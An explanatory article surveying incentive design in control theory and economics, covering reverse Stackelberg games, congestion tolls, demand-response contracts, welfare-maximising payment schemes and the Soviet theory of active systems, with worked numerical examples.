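# Designing incentives for many self-interested or learning agents: the difficulties and open problems identified in control theory

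## What incentive design is and why it is hard

Incentive design is the study of how one party can steer others whom it cannot command, by announcing in advance the reward or penalty for each action they might take. For example, a road authority sets tolls, an electricity company pays households to use less at peak hours, and a ride-hailing platform offers drivers a weekly bonus. The party that sets the terms is the designer, and the people, firms or programs that respond are the agents. Economists, who began working on the problem in the 1960s, usually speak of a principal and an agent. Control theorists, the engineers and mathematicians who study how to hold machines and processes at a desired state, took it up around 1970 and often speak of a leader and a follower.

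*A Perspective on Incentive Design* (Ratliff, Dong and colleagues, 2019), a control-theory survey, describes the problem as follows. The agent chooses an action u, and the designer gives a value v in return, typically a payment. J_A(u, v) measures how well the agent fares, and J_P(u, v) how well the designer fares. The designer announces an incentive rule γ, which assigns a payment γ(u) to every action the agent might take, rather than choosing v outright. Knowing the rule, the agent chooses the u that maximizes J_A(u, γ(u)), and the designer pays γ(u).

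Suppose a driver would accept 30 fares a week without a bonus, and would need at least 80 dollars beyond what the extra fares earn to accept ten more. If the platform pays a 100-dollar bonus for accepting 40 or more fares a week, the driver is 20 dollars better off accepting 40 than 30, and so accepts 40. The platform gains if the ten extra fares bring it more than 100 dollars.

Ratliff and colleagues define success as finding the pair (u_d, v_d) the designer likes best and a rule with γ(u_d) = v_d under which u_d is also the agent's best choice. Taken literally, this definition allows the platform to fine every driver who accepts any number of fares other than 40. The platform could then get 40 fares without paying a bonus, which it would like even better, but drivers who can work elsewhere would leave. Economists exclude such schemes by requiring voluntary participation, which means that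 no agent may end up worse off than if it had stayed out. The law often narrows the choice further, for instance when a regulator allows an electricity company only tariffs of a certain form, with a cap.

Control theorists have a developed body of results, the theory of reverse Stackelberg games, on finding γ when the designer knows J_A. Usually the designer does not know it, and the agents may not either, since people using a new service are often still finding out what it is worth to them.

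### Two roads

Having many agents adds a further difficulty because each agent's action changes what the others face. In a standard example, usually credited to the economist Arthur Pigou, a large number of drivers choose between two roads connecting the same two towns. The first road always takes 1 hour. The second takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it.

As long as x is below 1, the second road is faster, so any driver on the first road gains by switching. Everyone ends up on the second road and spends an hour. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

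The social cost, here the drivers' total travel time, is (1 − x) · 1 + x · x, or 1 − x + x². It is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 0.75. Half the drivers then still spend an hour and the other half spend thirty minutes, so nobody's journey is longer than before. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable social cost, which in this example is 1/0.75, or four thirds.

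Drivers miss the better outcome because of an externality, a harm that one agent's action does to others and that the agent does not bear. A driver who joins the second road spends x hours on it and also delays the share x of drivers already there, by a total of another x hours. A marginal-cost toll charges the driver for exactly this added delay, which is 0.5 at the even split. With money measured in hours of travel, a toll of 0.5 raises the total cost of the second road to x + 0.5, compared with 1 on the other road. The two are equal at x = 0.5, so the even split becomes the equilibrium.

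The toll alone leaves drivers no better off. Those on the first road spend an hour, and those on the second spend half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, so each still bears a cost of 1. The saving of 0.25 equals the toll revenue, which social cost leaves out because a toll only transfers money. Drivers gain if the authority returns the revenue, for example as an equal dividend of 0.25 each. The dividend does not change how drivers split between the roads, because they receive it on either one.

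The two roads have a single equilibrium outcome, but many games have several, which is why the definition of the price of anarchy refers to the worst. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, describes a game in which two neighbours each receive 1 if both keep an old habit, 1 + α if both adopt a new one, and nothing if they differ. Everyone keeping the old habit is an equilibrium however large α is. A person with three neighbours on the old habit and two on the new is willing to switch only if 2(1 + α) ≥ 3, or α ≥ 1/2. A designer may need to pay people only until enough of them have switched, but the toll has to stay because drivers would drift back to the second road once the authority lifted it.

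### A controlled system with aims of its own

This arrangement is familiar from control theory, where a controller measures the state of a plant, the system under control, and adjusts an input to bring it towards a target. Ratliff and colleagues describe the designer as the controller and the agent as the plant. A road authority that cannot predict how drivers will react to a toll can still count cars, raise the toll when more than half take the second road, and lower it when fewer do.

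The same framework can also model an environment that changes along with the agents. Ratliff and colleagues model a city as a set of places where passengers queue for rides. If q_t lists the queue lengths at time t, then q_{t+1} = f(q_t, u_t, v_t, t), so the next queues depend on the current ones, where the drivers go and what the platform pays them. A platform that wants short waits has to pay drivers to be where the queues are about to grow. Control theorists typically first work out what performance is both desirable and achievable, then design payments that keep the system close to it.

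Incentive design is hard because the agents being controlled, unlike a furnace, know the controller's rule and can change their behaviour to exploit it. Many electricity companies pay households for using less than a baseline, which the company computes from past consumption. Suppose the baseline is the previous week's daily average and the payment is 1 dollar per kilowatt-hour saved. A household that normally uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day and can manage with 8 earns 2 dollars. If it wastes 4 extra kilowatt-hours on each of the seven days before, the baseline rises to 14 and using 8 earns 6 dollars. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour the waste costs 2.80 dollars, so the household is 1.20 dollars better off than if it had not inflated its baseline. The company has paid three times as much and caused 28 kilowatt-hours of extra consumption. These numbers are invented, but Ratliff and colleagues cite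 evidence that customers do inflate their baselines.

Timing causes trouble even when nobody is trying to game the rule. Suppose the toll is set correctly at 0.5 and every driver chooses, each morning, whichever road cost less the day before. If 60 percent took the second road yesterday, it cost 1.1 and the first cost 1, so today everybody takes the first. The empty second road would have cost only 0.5, so tomorrow everybody takes that one, and the day after they all go back. From today on, the social cost is 1 each day, the same as with no toll. With the same toll and the same equilibrium, the split settles close to one half if only a small fraction of drivers reconsiders each morning.

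A related mistake is to assume that the other parties' behaviour is fixed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning (the training of programs by trial and reward), points out that an agent may treat the others as part of its environment as long as their behaviour does not change. This simplification fails when all of them are learning at once. A designer who estimates how a population responds to prices runs the same risk, because the population's behaviour may have changed since the estimate was made.

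Incentive design is also hard because the plant, the system being controlled, consists of people. An engineer may apply any voltage that a motor can tolerate, but Ye and colleagues note that ethical and practical considerations restrict the interventions a policymaker can use. They add that these restrictions call for more sophisticated models than engineered systems need.

### What each field assumes and lacks

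Ratliff and colleagues ask five things of a usable scheme:

- It accounts for how people behave, including competition between users and deliberate attempts to exploit the rules.
- It has sound economic properties: voluntary participation, budget balance (the payments collected cover the payments made), high social welfare, and incentive compatibility, meaning that each agent does best by choosing the option meant for it or by reporting truthfully.
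- It works in a changing environment, physical dynamics included.
- It needs little prior knowledge and still comes with a performance guarantee.
- It rests on models that people can interpret, so that the results generalise and can inform regulation.

Economists do best on truthfulness, participation and interpretability, but their methods rely on strong assumptions. The designer typically starts with a probability distribution over the kinds of agent it may meet, and the agents' preferences have a convenient mathematical shape, such as diminishing returns. Most of the classical models are static. They also grow quickly with the number of kinds of agent. To make sure that no kind prefers an option meant for another, the designer has to check m(m − 1) comparisons for m kinds, or 380 for 20. Economists have since developed contracts for preferences that change over time, but Ratliff and colleagues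 judge the assumptions often too restrictive when the state is physical, such as the temperature of a house.

Control theorists handle time and physical dynamics well. They usually assume that the designer knows the equations of motion, at least up to some parameters, knows the probabilities of outside disturbances, and has reliable measurements. The last assumption seems the most limiting, because it rules out hidden preferences and hidden actions, and so excludes cases like the household with the padded baseline. Control theorists also give little attention to participation. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg games, Part I*, observe that an agent's right to withdraw, central to contract theory, does not appear directly in the control formulation. When control theorists do allow for unknown quantities, they usually estimate them and prove that the scheme works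 in the long run, which a market with many agents and shifting conditions may never reach.

Machine-learning methods require the least prior knowledge. The designer tries incentive rules in sequence, and researchers bound its regret, which is the accumulated loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. For example, a firm that hires online workers for small tasks may want to find the best mix of base pay and quality bonus. It can keep an optimistic estimate of what each payment scheme yields and always offer the scheme with the highest estimate. This procedure is close to optimal under its assumptions, but the firm must try every scheme once before it learns anything useful, so a thousand candidate schemes use up a thousand tasks. The procedure also assumes that each worker appears only once and comes from an unchanging pool. A returning worker may do poor work on purpose if that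 leads the firm to offer more next time. Most of this research also leaves out incentive compatibility and participation.

No field meets all five demands, but different fields miss different ones, so the survey argues for combining their methods. This is reasonable, but a combined method can require the assumptions of each method it draws on. Two of the researchers behind the survey had already built an adaptive scheme that estimates an agent's preferences while giving it incentives, and steers its action towards the target. The proof assumes independent noise and responses that stay varied enough to be informative, a condition the survey describes as very difficult to verify.

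### Six open questions

In the full problem, as Ratliff and colleagues state it, agents interact with the designer repeatedly and change their decisions in response to what the designer does. The designer cannot observe their preferences or actions, has a limited budget or other constraints, and works in an environment that also changes independently. There may be several designers. Nobody had solved this version as of 2019, and the survey divides the work towards a solution into six questions.

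One difficulty is that agents do not maximise anything very consistently. The survey cites cities where charges for driving into a central zone had little effect on congestion or made it worse, an example of a perverse incentive. It suggests that drivers got used to the price and that the charge did not account for differences in how people trade time against money. Such schemes may also raise house prices inside the zone, as residents pay more to avoid the charge. Psychologists and economists have better models of choice, such as those that include loss aversion, but have tested them mostly on static problems with two outcomes. A designer could instead look for rules that work however people behave, but those rules tend to be very cautious.

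Another question is whether uncertainty can help. In some road networks, average travel time falls when drivers know only some of the routes, so a designer might choose what to reveal as well as what to charge. It is unclear whether a designer can reveal information selectively without discriminating unfairly between those who receive it and those who don't.

A rule that maximises total welfare can still treat particular groups unfairly. The survey gives the example of demand-based parking prices, which can shut out people who live in busy districts. Preliminary results suggest that efficiency may be easier to combine with fairness over many interactions than with fairness in each one. Some fairness criteria make a steep loss of efficiency unavoidable.

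Most of the theory assumes a single designer. However, drivers and passengers switch between ride-hailing platforms, and little is known about how competing incentives affect people who can switch repeatedly. Early results suggest that rival platforms may all settle on short-sighted strategies and stop experimenting. Different firms' pricing algorithms may also raise prices together, sometimes without anyone intending it.

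Knowing how to put structure into model-free learning would help with all the other questions. For example, if the designer's cost is a linear function of a few features of its action, the designer can learn a few coefficients instead of the value of each action separately. Ratliff and colleagues also suggest comparing a learning designer's results with those a fully informed designer could achieve, which would show when it is better to gather information first and use a model.

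The last difficulty is predicting how well an untried rule will work. Firms usually run randomised comparisons, but frequent ones can reduce revenue and provoke complaints of unequal treatment. They can instead estimate a new rule's effect from data on old ones, but unobserved causes can bias the estimate. For example, a reward offered through a phone app may appear to work because its recipients are young, then fail when the designer offers it another way. Statistical methods exist for this problem, but almost all assume a static system and ignore whether agents will participate and report truthfully.

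### Earlier surveys and two separate traditions

The leader-follower game comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market with two firms, one of which can act before the other. Control theorists adopted his game in the 1970s for large systems with several levels of decision. Ratliff and colleagues refer readers to two papers that G. J. Olsder published in 2009 for much of the work up to that date. Groot and colleagues then clarified the terminology, which had become an obstacle. Researchers had studied the same game, in which the leader announces a rule before the follower acts, as an incentive problem, an inverse Stackelberg game and a reverse Stackelberg game. Groot and colleagues found applications to tolls, electricity prices and internet bandwidth, but these were mostly theoretical, and they concluded that real-life use "remains a challenge".

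Later documents brought incentive design to a wider audience. In *Control for Societal-Scale Challenges Roadmap 2030*, the 2023 road map of the IEEE Control Systems Society, Alleyne, Allgöwer and colleagues include the sharing economy among the field's societal drivers and data-driven mechanism design among its emerging methods. Ye and colleagues endorse the road map's ambition and focus on raising people's awareness of a collective benefit, whereas most earlier authors focused on payment.

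A parallel line of research developed in Moscow. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, compares the economists' theory of mechanism design with the theory of active systems, which V. N. Burkov founded at the Institute of Control Sciences in 1969. Burkov calls a part of a system an active element if it has its own aims. Under his "fair play" principle, the planner gives each subordinate the plan that is best for that subordinate according to its own report, chosen from a set that the report cannot influence, so the subordinate gains nothing by lying. Economists reached a closely related result, the revelation principle, between 1973 and 1979. Yuri Germeier, also in Moscow, published a theorem in 1971 on games in which a leader announces how its action will depend on the follower's choice. Groot and colleagues trace the name "reversed Stackelberg game" for such games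 to a 1981 paper. Novikov notes that economists had independently begun to study payment schedules of this kind in the same years as Germeier.

The overlap between economics and control theory can be close. Suppose three departments want 2, 5 and 8 units of a resource and only 10 are available. Under a common ceiling of 4, any department that asks for less gets what it asks for, so the departments receive 2, 4 and 4. The second department gains nothing by asking for more than 5, because the ceiling stays at 4. Economists call this the uniform rule, and Novikov identifies it with the serial allocation mechanism of Burkov's school.

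Yet citation between the two traditions has run mostly one way. In the early years neither cited the other. Since the 1990s Burkov's school has systematically related its results to those of the economists, while the core literature of mechanism design still does not cite Burkov's or Germeier's school. Language partly explains why, since Burkov's school published almost nothing original in English for a long time after 1971. But the school's main journal appeared in English translation throughout, Germeier's book came out in English in 1986, and Novikov still found no references to such editions in the core economics literature. The two sides also worked on some of the same problems. In the 1970s and 1980s Western economists analysed the Soviet system of targets and bonuses without mentioning Burkov's school, and a 2021 survey by the school did not mention their work either. Novikov attributes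 the economists' failure to cite the Russians mainly to the separation between economists and control theorists as communities, and secondarily to differences of terminology. The groups also valued different results. Economists wanted general theorems, including impossibility theorems, while the Russians wanted the best mechanism in a workable class and a catalogue of standard solutions. Novikov leads the later Russian school, so his scores for who is ahead in which area deserve some caution, though he concedes that there are hardly any independent assessments of the Russian deployments.

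His history also includes exceptions to the survey's comparison of fields. Ratliff and colleagues describe economists as relying on a known probability distribution and control theorists as trusting their data. Burkov's school came out of control theory, but it treated truthful reporting as a central problem from the start and sought the best guaranteed result over a set of possibilities instead of the best average. Some economists worked with worst cases as early as 1978, and many have done so since 2005. A designer who lacks a reliable prior distribution therefore has more work to draw on than the 2019 comparison suggests. However, much of the Russian work assumes a subordinate who carries out a plan, which differs from a driver choosing a road.

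## Choosing a target and a payment rule when preferences are known

A designer who already knows what the agents want has no need to guard against false reports. It can go straight to choosing an outcome and finding a rule that produces it. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, set out a general method for this case, after several control theorists had solved particular examples by techniques that looked "somewhat specialized and magical". The method has three steps:

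1. The designer works out which action u and payment v it would choose if the agent cooperated fully. This pair is the target.
2. It works out how the agent would respond to any given rule.
3. It looks for a rule that passes through the target and makes the target the agent's own best choice.

If the third step succeeds, no other rule can give the designer a better outcome, because the designer already gets the best outcome possible under full cooperation.

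### A line through the target

Suppose the designer wants the agent to choose u = 2 and receive a payment v = 1, and the agent maximises v − (u − 1)²/2. If the payment doesn't depend on u, the agent chooses u = 1. Under the rule v = 1 + (u − 2), the agent's payoff is u − 1 − (u − 1)²/2. This is highest at u = 2, where the payment is 1, as the designer wanted.

If the designer paid 1 regardless of the action, the agent would stay at u = 1. A price per unit changes the action, but it also determines the payment. At price p the agent chooses 1 + p and receives p(1 + p), so a price of 1 brings about u = 2 but costs the designer 2. The rule above also pays 1 for each extra unit, but it subtracts a fixed charge of 1, which lowers the total payment to the target.

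Rules of this kind have the form v = v_t + A(u − u_t), where (u_t, v_t) is the target and A is a slope. Ho and colleagues call a problem linearly incentive-controllable if some A makes the target the agent's best choice. In the example, the agent increases its effort until the extra payment equals the extra cost. At u = 2 the extra cost is 1 per unit of effort, so A has to be 1. No slope works if v does not affect the agent's payoff.

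Ho and colleagues apply the method to an electricity company with limited capacity, whose regulator caps its profit per unit sold. As an invented example, suppose capacity is 10 units, the profit cap is 1.50 dollars per unit, and generating q units costs 0.1q² dollars. Customers who already use q units value a small additional amount at 12 − q dollars per unit. The company's best permitted outcome is to sell all 10 units for 25 dollars, which covers 10 dollars of generating cost and 15 dollars of profit. Customers buy 10 units at a price of 2 dollars each, but this brings in only 20 dollars, so the company adds a fixed charge of 5 dollars. A tariff whose price falls in steps as use rises can reach the same outcome, but the company then has to check that customers would not do better at a quite different level of use.

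*Reverse Stackelberg Games* (Groot, 2013), a thesis on the theory and its use in traffic control, explains with a picture when the third step works. The picture shows the region of all combinations of action and payment that the agent likes at least as well as the target. The payment rule may touch this region only at the target, because the agent might choose any other point where they meet. In the scalar example, the region lies on or above the curve v = 0.5 + (u − 1)²/2, and the line v = u − 1 touches that curve only at u = 2.

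A straight-line rule fails if the target sits in a hollow of the region's boundary, which can happen when the agent has two convenient ways of working and dislikes anything in between. A curved rule, or one with a jump, may still work. Some targets cannot be achieved with any permitted rule. If the designer in the example may not fine the agent, it cannot get u = 2 for a payment of 0.4, because the agent would bear a cost of 0.5 and does better by staying at u = 1.

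### Errors about the agent

The slope and the fixed charge both depend on what the designer believes about the agent. If the agent's preferred action is really 0.5, the same rule yields u = 1.5 and v = 0.5. The rule still moves the agent one unit from its preferred action, but the designer gets neither the action nor the payment it targeted. The agent gains nothing from the scheme, since the payment only just covers its cost. An agent whose preferred action was 0.4 would be worse off than if it had stayed out. Even if the designer learned the true preference, it could not achieve the original target, because an agent that prefers 0.5 bears a cost of 1.125 at u = 2 and would refuse that action for a payment of 1.

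Many rules pass through the same target, so the designer can look for one that is less affected by such errors. If the designer subtracts (u − 2)² from the payment, the expected agent still chooses 2 and receives 1, while an agent that prefers 0.5 chooses about 1.83 instead of 1.5. But this second agent ends up 0.08 worse off than if it had stayed out, whereas it broke even under the straight line, so the rule that keeps its action closer to the target is also more likely to drive it away.

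When the designer controls several kinds of payment, more than one rule reaches a given target, even among linear rules. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, in *A Full Characterization of the Set of Optimal Affine Solutions*, describe all the linear rules that do so in a one-period problem. The designer can then choose among them by a second criterion, such as how much harm the agent's mistakes do under each rule. These methods limit the damage from a small error, but they still rely on the designer's belief about what the agent prefers, which the designer may have to estimate from responses to past payments.

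### Threats and commitment

A crude way to complete the third step is to announce a severe punishment for anything but the target. Ho and colleagues object that the punishment may also hurt the designer, in which case the agent may not believe the threat.

Linear rules make the penalty proportional to the deviation, which reduces the difficulty but does not remove it. Groot and colleagues give an example in which v is an action that has a cost for the designer, rather than a payment of money. The designer's cost is (u − 5)² + v² and the agent's is u² + v² − uv, so the designer would like u = 5 and v = 0. If the designer fixes v, the agent replies with u = v/2, and the designer's best choice is v = 2, at a cost of 20. Under the rule v = 2u − 10, the agent's cost becomes 3u² − 30u + 100, which is smallest at u = 5. The rule then gives v = 0, so the designer's cost is 0.

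Suppose the agent chooses 4 anyway. The rule requires v = −2, which gives the designer a cost of 5, but the designer could ignore the rule, set v = 0 and reduce that cost to 1. An agent that expects the designer to back down will choose u = 0 and bear no cost, instead of the 25 it bears at the target. The whole reduction in the designer's cost from 20 to 0 therefore depends on the designer's ability to bind itself in advance.

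When the incentive is money, agents tend to doubt the designer's promise rather than its threat, because a designer that has already benefited from the work would rather not pay for it. A contract or a published tariff usually removes this doubt. In repeated dealings, Ho and colleagues note, the designer can also punish a deviation for one period, for two, or for the rest of the game. But Groot points out that longer punishments require the designer to use rules that miss its own target, and that research on such strategies had not worked out how much the designer loses as a result.

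### Several agents and a changing state

When several agents' choices interact, most researchers assume that the agents settle at a Nash equilibrium among themselves, and look for a rule that makes the target one. Alternatively, the designer can choose payments that make all the agents' objectives identical except for a constant, and then treat the group as a single agent. Groot reports that this approach works if the agents' costs are smooth and convex and some further conditions hold. Under similar conditions, a designer that observes only a weighted sum of the actions, such as the total load on a power line, can do as well as one that observes each action.

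The same problem arises at every level of a chain of command, since a regional manager responds to head office's incentives and also sets incentives for the branches. *Static multilevel reverse Stackelberg games* (2022) constructs infinitely many linear rules for such chains, under weaker conditions on the agents' objectives than earlier work required. The top level can use the free parameters in these rules to pursue a second aim.

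If the state of the system changes over time, the designer can compute a target and a rule for every period in advance, which turns the problem into a series of one-period problems. This plan does not respond to surprises, so a designer who wants to respond needs a rule that depends on the current state as well as the action. If the designer cannot see the action directly, it can often infer the action from two successive states and its own last move, as Ho and colleagues observe.

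Most results for changing systems assume linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which Groot does not expect to hold in most real applications. She also notes that many published "incentive strategies" depend only on the state. Strictly speaking, these are not reverse Stackelberg rules, because the agent's action does not directly determine what it receives.

### Counting the cost of the payments

The first step of the three-step method has no sensible answer when the designer pays with its own money, because a designer that would rather not pay would ask a fully cooperative agent for u = 2 and an enormous payment. The electricity company avoids this only because the regulator caps its profit. Elsewhere, the limit has to come from voluntary participation. If each unit of u is worth 1 to the designer in the scalar example, the target u = 2, v = 1 earns it 1, the same as the agent's unpaid choice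 of u = 1. The lowest payment the agent would accept for u = 2 is 0.5, which leaves the designer 1.5.

Matt, Bolognani and Dörfler (2026), in *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control*, say that the earlier control literature generally ignored the cost of the payments. They also drop the separate target. Their designer chooses the parameters of a payment formula to minimise its total cost, including payments, and the outcome is whatever the agent does in response. They have in mind arrangements like the Swiss transmission operator's voltage support programme, which pays power plants and local grid companies by a formula that depends on the voltage. The formula stays fixed for long periods while the participants respond to the grid in real time.

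In the simplest version, a quantity x changes according to x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k, where u_k is the agent's effort in period k. In each period, the designer bears a cost Q(x − x_ref)² for missing its reference value x_ref, plus the payment to the agent. The agent's effort costs it Ru². The payment is Θ(x − x_ref)u, and the designer chooses only the number Θ. An agent that cares only about the current period sets u = Θ(x − x_ref)/(2R), so its effort is proportional to the error. Half the payment covers the cost of the effort and the agent keeps the rest, so it never loses by taking part.

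The error settles only if A + BΘ/(2R) lies between −1 and 1. Otherwise the agent either corrects too little to stop the drift or overcorrects by more each time. With several state variables, every eigenvalue of A + ½BR⁻¹Θᵀ must have absolute value below 1.

Matt and colleagues use A = 0.4 and B = Q = R = x_ref = 1 in a numerical example. Over a long horizon their formula gives Θ = −5/3, so the agent receives 5/3 times the shortfall, x_ref − x, for each unit of effort. With these payments x settles at 0.58 instead of falling to 0, and the designer's cost per period is 0.42 instead of 1. Payments account for 0.24 of that 0.42. Some shortfall always remains because the agent makes an effort only when x is below the target.

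The social cost, which excludes the payment, is 0.30 per period. Holding x at the best constant level would lower it to 0.26, but the designer stops short of that level to limit the agent's profit, which is half of every payment.

The most useful result is that the best long-run Θ, which is QB/(A − 1), does not depend on R, the agent's private cost of effort. An agent with a higher R does less for a given Θ and receives less in proportion, and the two effects cancel. The designer still needs a lower bound on R, because with the numbers above, an agent with R below about 0.6 would react so strongly that the error grows. If A = 1, so that x stays where it is without effort, the best Θ does depend on R. It is then −1 for R = 1 and about −1.56 for R = 2.

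All of this also depends on the agent being short-sighted. With A = 0.4 and Θ = −5/3, an agent that planned ahead could push x from 10 to −10 and back by alternating efforts of −14 and 14. It would be paid about 233 per period on average and spend 196, and larger swings would earn it even more. A real programme would limit the effort it pays for, but a formula that rewards correcting errors gives a far-sighted agent a reason to create them. Matt and colleagues leave far-sighted agents, and groups of agents who might collude, to future work.

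### Welfare, participation and a balanced budget

A public regulator may have no money of its own to spend and no power to stop agents from leaving. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines how much welfare such a regulator can achieve when it knows all the payoffs. The payments must add up to zero whatever the agents do, and no agent may end up worse off than at a baseline, usually the equilibrium without regulation. The outcome must also be a Nash equilibrium, and no other outcome may make some agents better off without making others worse off. When preferences are private, impossibility results rule out meeting such combinations of requirements in some settings.

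Because the payments sum to zero, they don't change the total of the agents' payoffs. If no agent is to lose, this total must be at least as high as at the baseline. If it is higher, the regulator can compensate the losers and divide the remainder in any proportions.

In one example, two agents choose x₁ and x₂ respectively. Without payments, they settle at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0, with payoffs of 0 and −16. The sum of the payoffs is highest at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, where the payoffs are 12 and −20. The first agent gains 12 from this change and the second loses 4, so if the first pays the second 8, both are 4 better off than without payments. The payments also have to vary with the actions, so that neither agent gains by moving away from this point.

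A regulator may instead want to give some agents more weight than others. Yan and colleagues prove that with three or more agents, the condition on the sum is the only restriction on the regulator's target, provided the payoffs and the welfare function meet certain concavity and smoothness conditions. With two agents, the target must also be a point where slightly changing at least one of the two actions would leave the sum of payoffs unchanged. This is because whatever one agent receives the other pays, so a payment that corrects one agent's incentive also determines how the other's payoff changes, and there is no third agent to absorb the difference.

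In the example, if the first agent's payoff counts for two thirds and the second's for one third, the extra restriction lowers the highest achievable weighted welfare from 3.2 to 2. Weighted welfare is highest at x₁ = 5.6 and x₂ = 3.2, which satisfies the condition on the sum but not the extra restriction. The best point that satisfies both is x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2.

Yan and colleagues also describe an "agent priority paradox", in which giving one agent more weight can leave nobody better off. If the second agent gets three quarters of the weight in the same example, the regulator's best target becomes about x₁ = 1.17 and x₂ = 2, where the payoffs are −7.3 and −8.7. The second agent's payoff rises well above −16, but the two payoffs still sum to −16, so there is no surplus to divide. To keep the first agent from losing, the second has to hand over its whole gain, and both end up where they started.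 The paradox arises because weighted welfare counts payoffs before the payments, and a regulator that cared about payoffs after the payments would not choose this target.

In a larger example, 86 firms cut each other's production costs through joint research. The payments leave every firm better off than at the baseline, although some firms need compensation. When the firms affect each other only weakly and the regulator maximises the plain sum of payoffs, the firms at risk of losing are those with many partners, each with few partners of its own. A firm with five partners who work with nobody else would need a subsidy.

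Leaving outsiders out of the welfare function can make a scheme look better than it is. In another example, four firms sell similar products, and the regulator maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs. All four prices rise, by between 8 and 30 percent, and each firm ends up with the same payoff as before. Yan and colleagues present this as a way to control prices without harming companies, but the calculation leaves out the customers who pay the higher prices. A further example subtracts a pollution penalty from the firms' welfare, and a regulator could similarly add a term for customers.

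The participation guarantee in these results also does not ensure that every agent would choose to stay. It is defined relative to the payoff each agent would get if the scheme did not exist, whereas an agent deciding whether to withdraw would consider what it would get by leaving alone while the others stay. It might do better by leaving if it still benefited from the changes in their behaviour. The guarantee also holds only once actions have settled, and agents may lose before then. The regulator does not need to know how fast each agent adjusts, however. Yan and colleagues give conditions under which the actions reach the target whatever those speeds are, if each agent keeps moving in the direction that raises its own current payoff.

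### What remains open

*Reverse Stackelberg games, Part II* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) ends with a set of open issues, and Groot's thesis of the following year lists ten. The clearest progress since then concerns linear rules in one-period problems. Older results required the agent's costs to be smooth and strictly convex. *Optimal affine leader functions in reverse Stackelberg games* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2016) gives exact conditions for a linear rule to exist under weaker assumptions. It also describes the full set of such rules, which helps with another listed issue, limits on payments, because the designer can check whether any rule in the set respects them.

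Stability was also listed as an open problem, because nobody had guaranteed that a system would settle under a reverse Stackelberg rule. Matt and colleagues now have an exact condition for stability with one short-sighted agent and linear dynamics, and Yan and colleagues have a sufficient condition for many agents who adjust gradually. Neither condition covers agents who plan ahead.

Methods for computing these rules have improved less. Groot proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with its size. This follows because a designer restricted to constant rules faces an ordinary Stackelberg problem, which is NP-hard even when all the costs and constraints are linear. Designers of large schemes will therefore often have to accept an approximate rule, and Groot found little work on how far such a rule falls short of the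 best one. Even in the restricted problem that Matt and colleagues study, the designer's cost is generally not convex with several state variables, so their numerical method may stop at a rule that is only locally best.

Groot also found little on curved rules outside particular numerical examples, and no work on reverse Stackelberg games in which the designer and agent swap roles. Her list also includes application. Operators do use fixed formulas of this kind, as in the Swiss programme, but Matt and colleagues and Yan and colleagues got their results from proofs and simulations.

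## When preferences or actions are hidden

A designer who knows an agent's preferences can compute a payment rule that steers the agent to a target. An electricity company rarely knows its customers' preferences. It can't tell who is at home during the day, who has a medical reason to keep the house warm, or who would turn the heating down for a small reward. Economists call this problem of hidden preferences "adverse selection". In the separate problem of hidden action, or "moral hazard", the designer can't see what the agent did and has to base payment on some noisy consequence of it.

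### Menus of contracts

Suppose an electricity company pays customers to use less at peak hours, a practice known as demand response. Cutting use by u units costs a customer θu²/2 in inconvenience, where θ is the customer's type. Half the customers have θ = 1 and half have θ = 2, and each unit cut is worth 2 to the company. If the company knew each customer's type, it would ask each customer to cut until cutting one more unit would cost the customer 2. Low-cost customers would cut 2 units for a payment of 2, and high-cost customers would cut 1 unit for a payment of 1. These payments would just cover the customers' costs, and the company would gain 1.5 per customer on average.

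If the company can't tell low-cost customers from high-cost ones and offers both deals to everyone, low-cost customers take the deal meant for high-cost customers. Cutting 1 unit costs them 0.5 and pays 1, so they gain 0.5, while they gain nothing from cutting 2 units. Everyone then cuts 1 unit, and the company's average gain falls to 1. Hidden preferences can even close a market. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that used-car sales can stop if buyers can't recognise a good car, and Ratliff and colleagues warn that demand-response programmes may be inefficient for the same reason.

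The usual remedy is a menu of contracts. The designer offers one pair of action and payment, (u(θ), v(θ)), for each type, and lets agents choose. The menu has to satisfy two sets of constraints. Incentive compatibility requires that no type prefer another type's contract:

J_A(u(θ_i), v(θ_i); θ_i) ≥ J_A(u(θ_j), v(θ_j); θ_i) for all i and j.

Voluntary participation adds a second set, in which J̄_A is what staying out is worth:

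J_A(u(θ_i), v(θ_i); θ_i) ≥ J̄_A for all i.

Among the menus that satisfy both, the designer picks the one with the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs about how common each type is.

In the example, suppose high-cost customers cut u₂ units for a payment of u₂², which exactly covers their cost. A low-cost customer who took this contract would spend only u₂²/2 and keep the remaining u₂²/2. The company therefore has to leave low-cost customers the same surplus on their own contract. Economists call this surplus an information rent.

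The company could keep the original quantities by raising the payment for 2 units to 2.5, for an average gain of 1.25. It gains more by reducing the high-cost contract's quantity, u₂, below 1. At u₂ = 1 the last bit of curtailment is worth only what it costs, so a small reduction loses almost nothing and lowers the rent of every low-cost customer. The average gain is ½(2 − u₂²/2) + ½(2u₂ − u₂²), which is highest at u₂ = 2/3. Under the best menu, the company pays 20/9 for 2 units and 4/9 for 2/3 of a unit. Low-cost customers keep a rent of 2/9, high-cost customers break even, and the company gains 4/3 on average.

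Compared with full information, the company loses 1/6 per customer and customers gain 1/9. The remaining 1/18 is lost because high-cost customers curtail too little.

The best menu depends on the proportions of low-cost and high-cost customers the company expects. If nine in ten customers had low costs, the company would shrink the high-cost contract to 2/11 of a unit, because it would be paying the rent far more often. If the company misjudges these proportions, it earns less than it could, but customers still choose the contracts meant for them because the proportions do not appear in either set of constraints.

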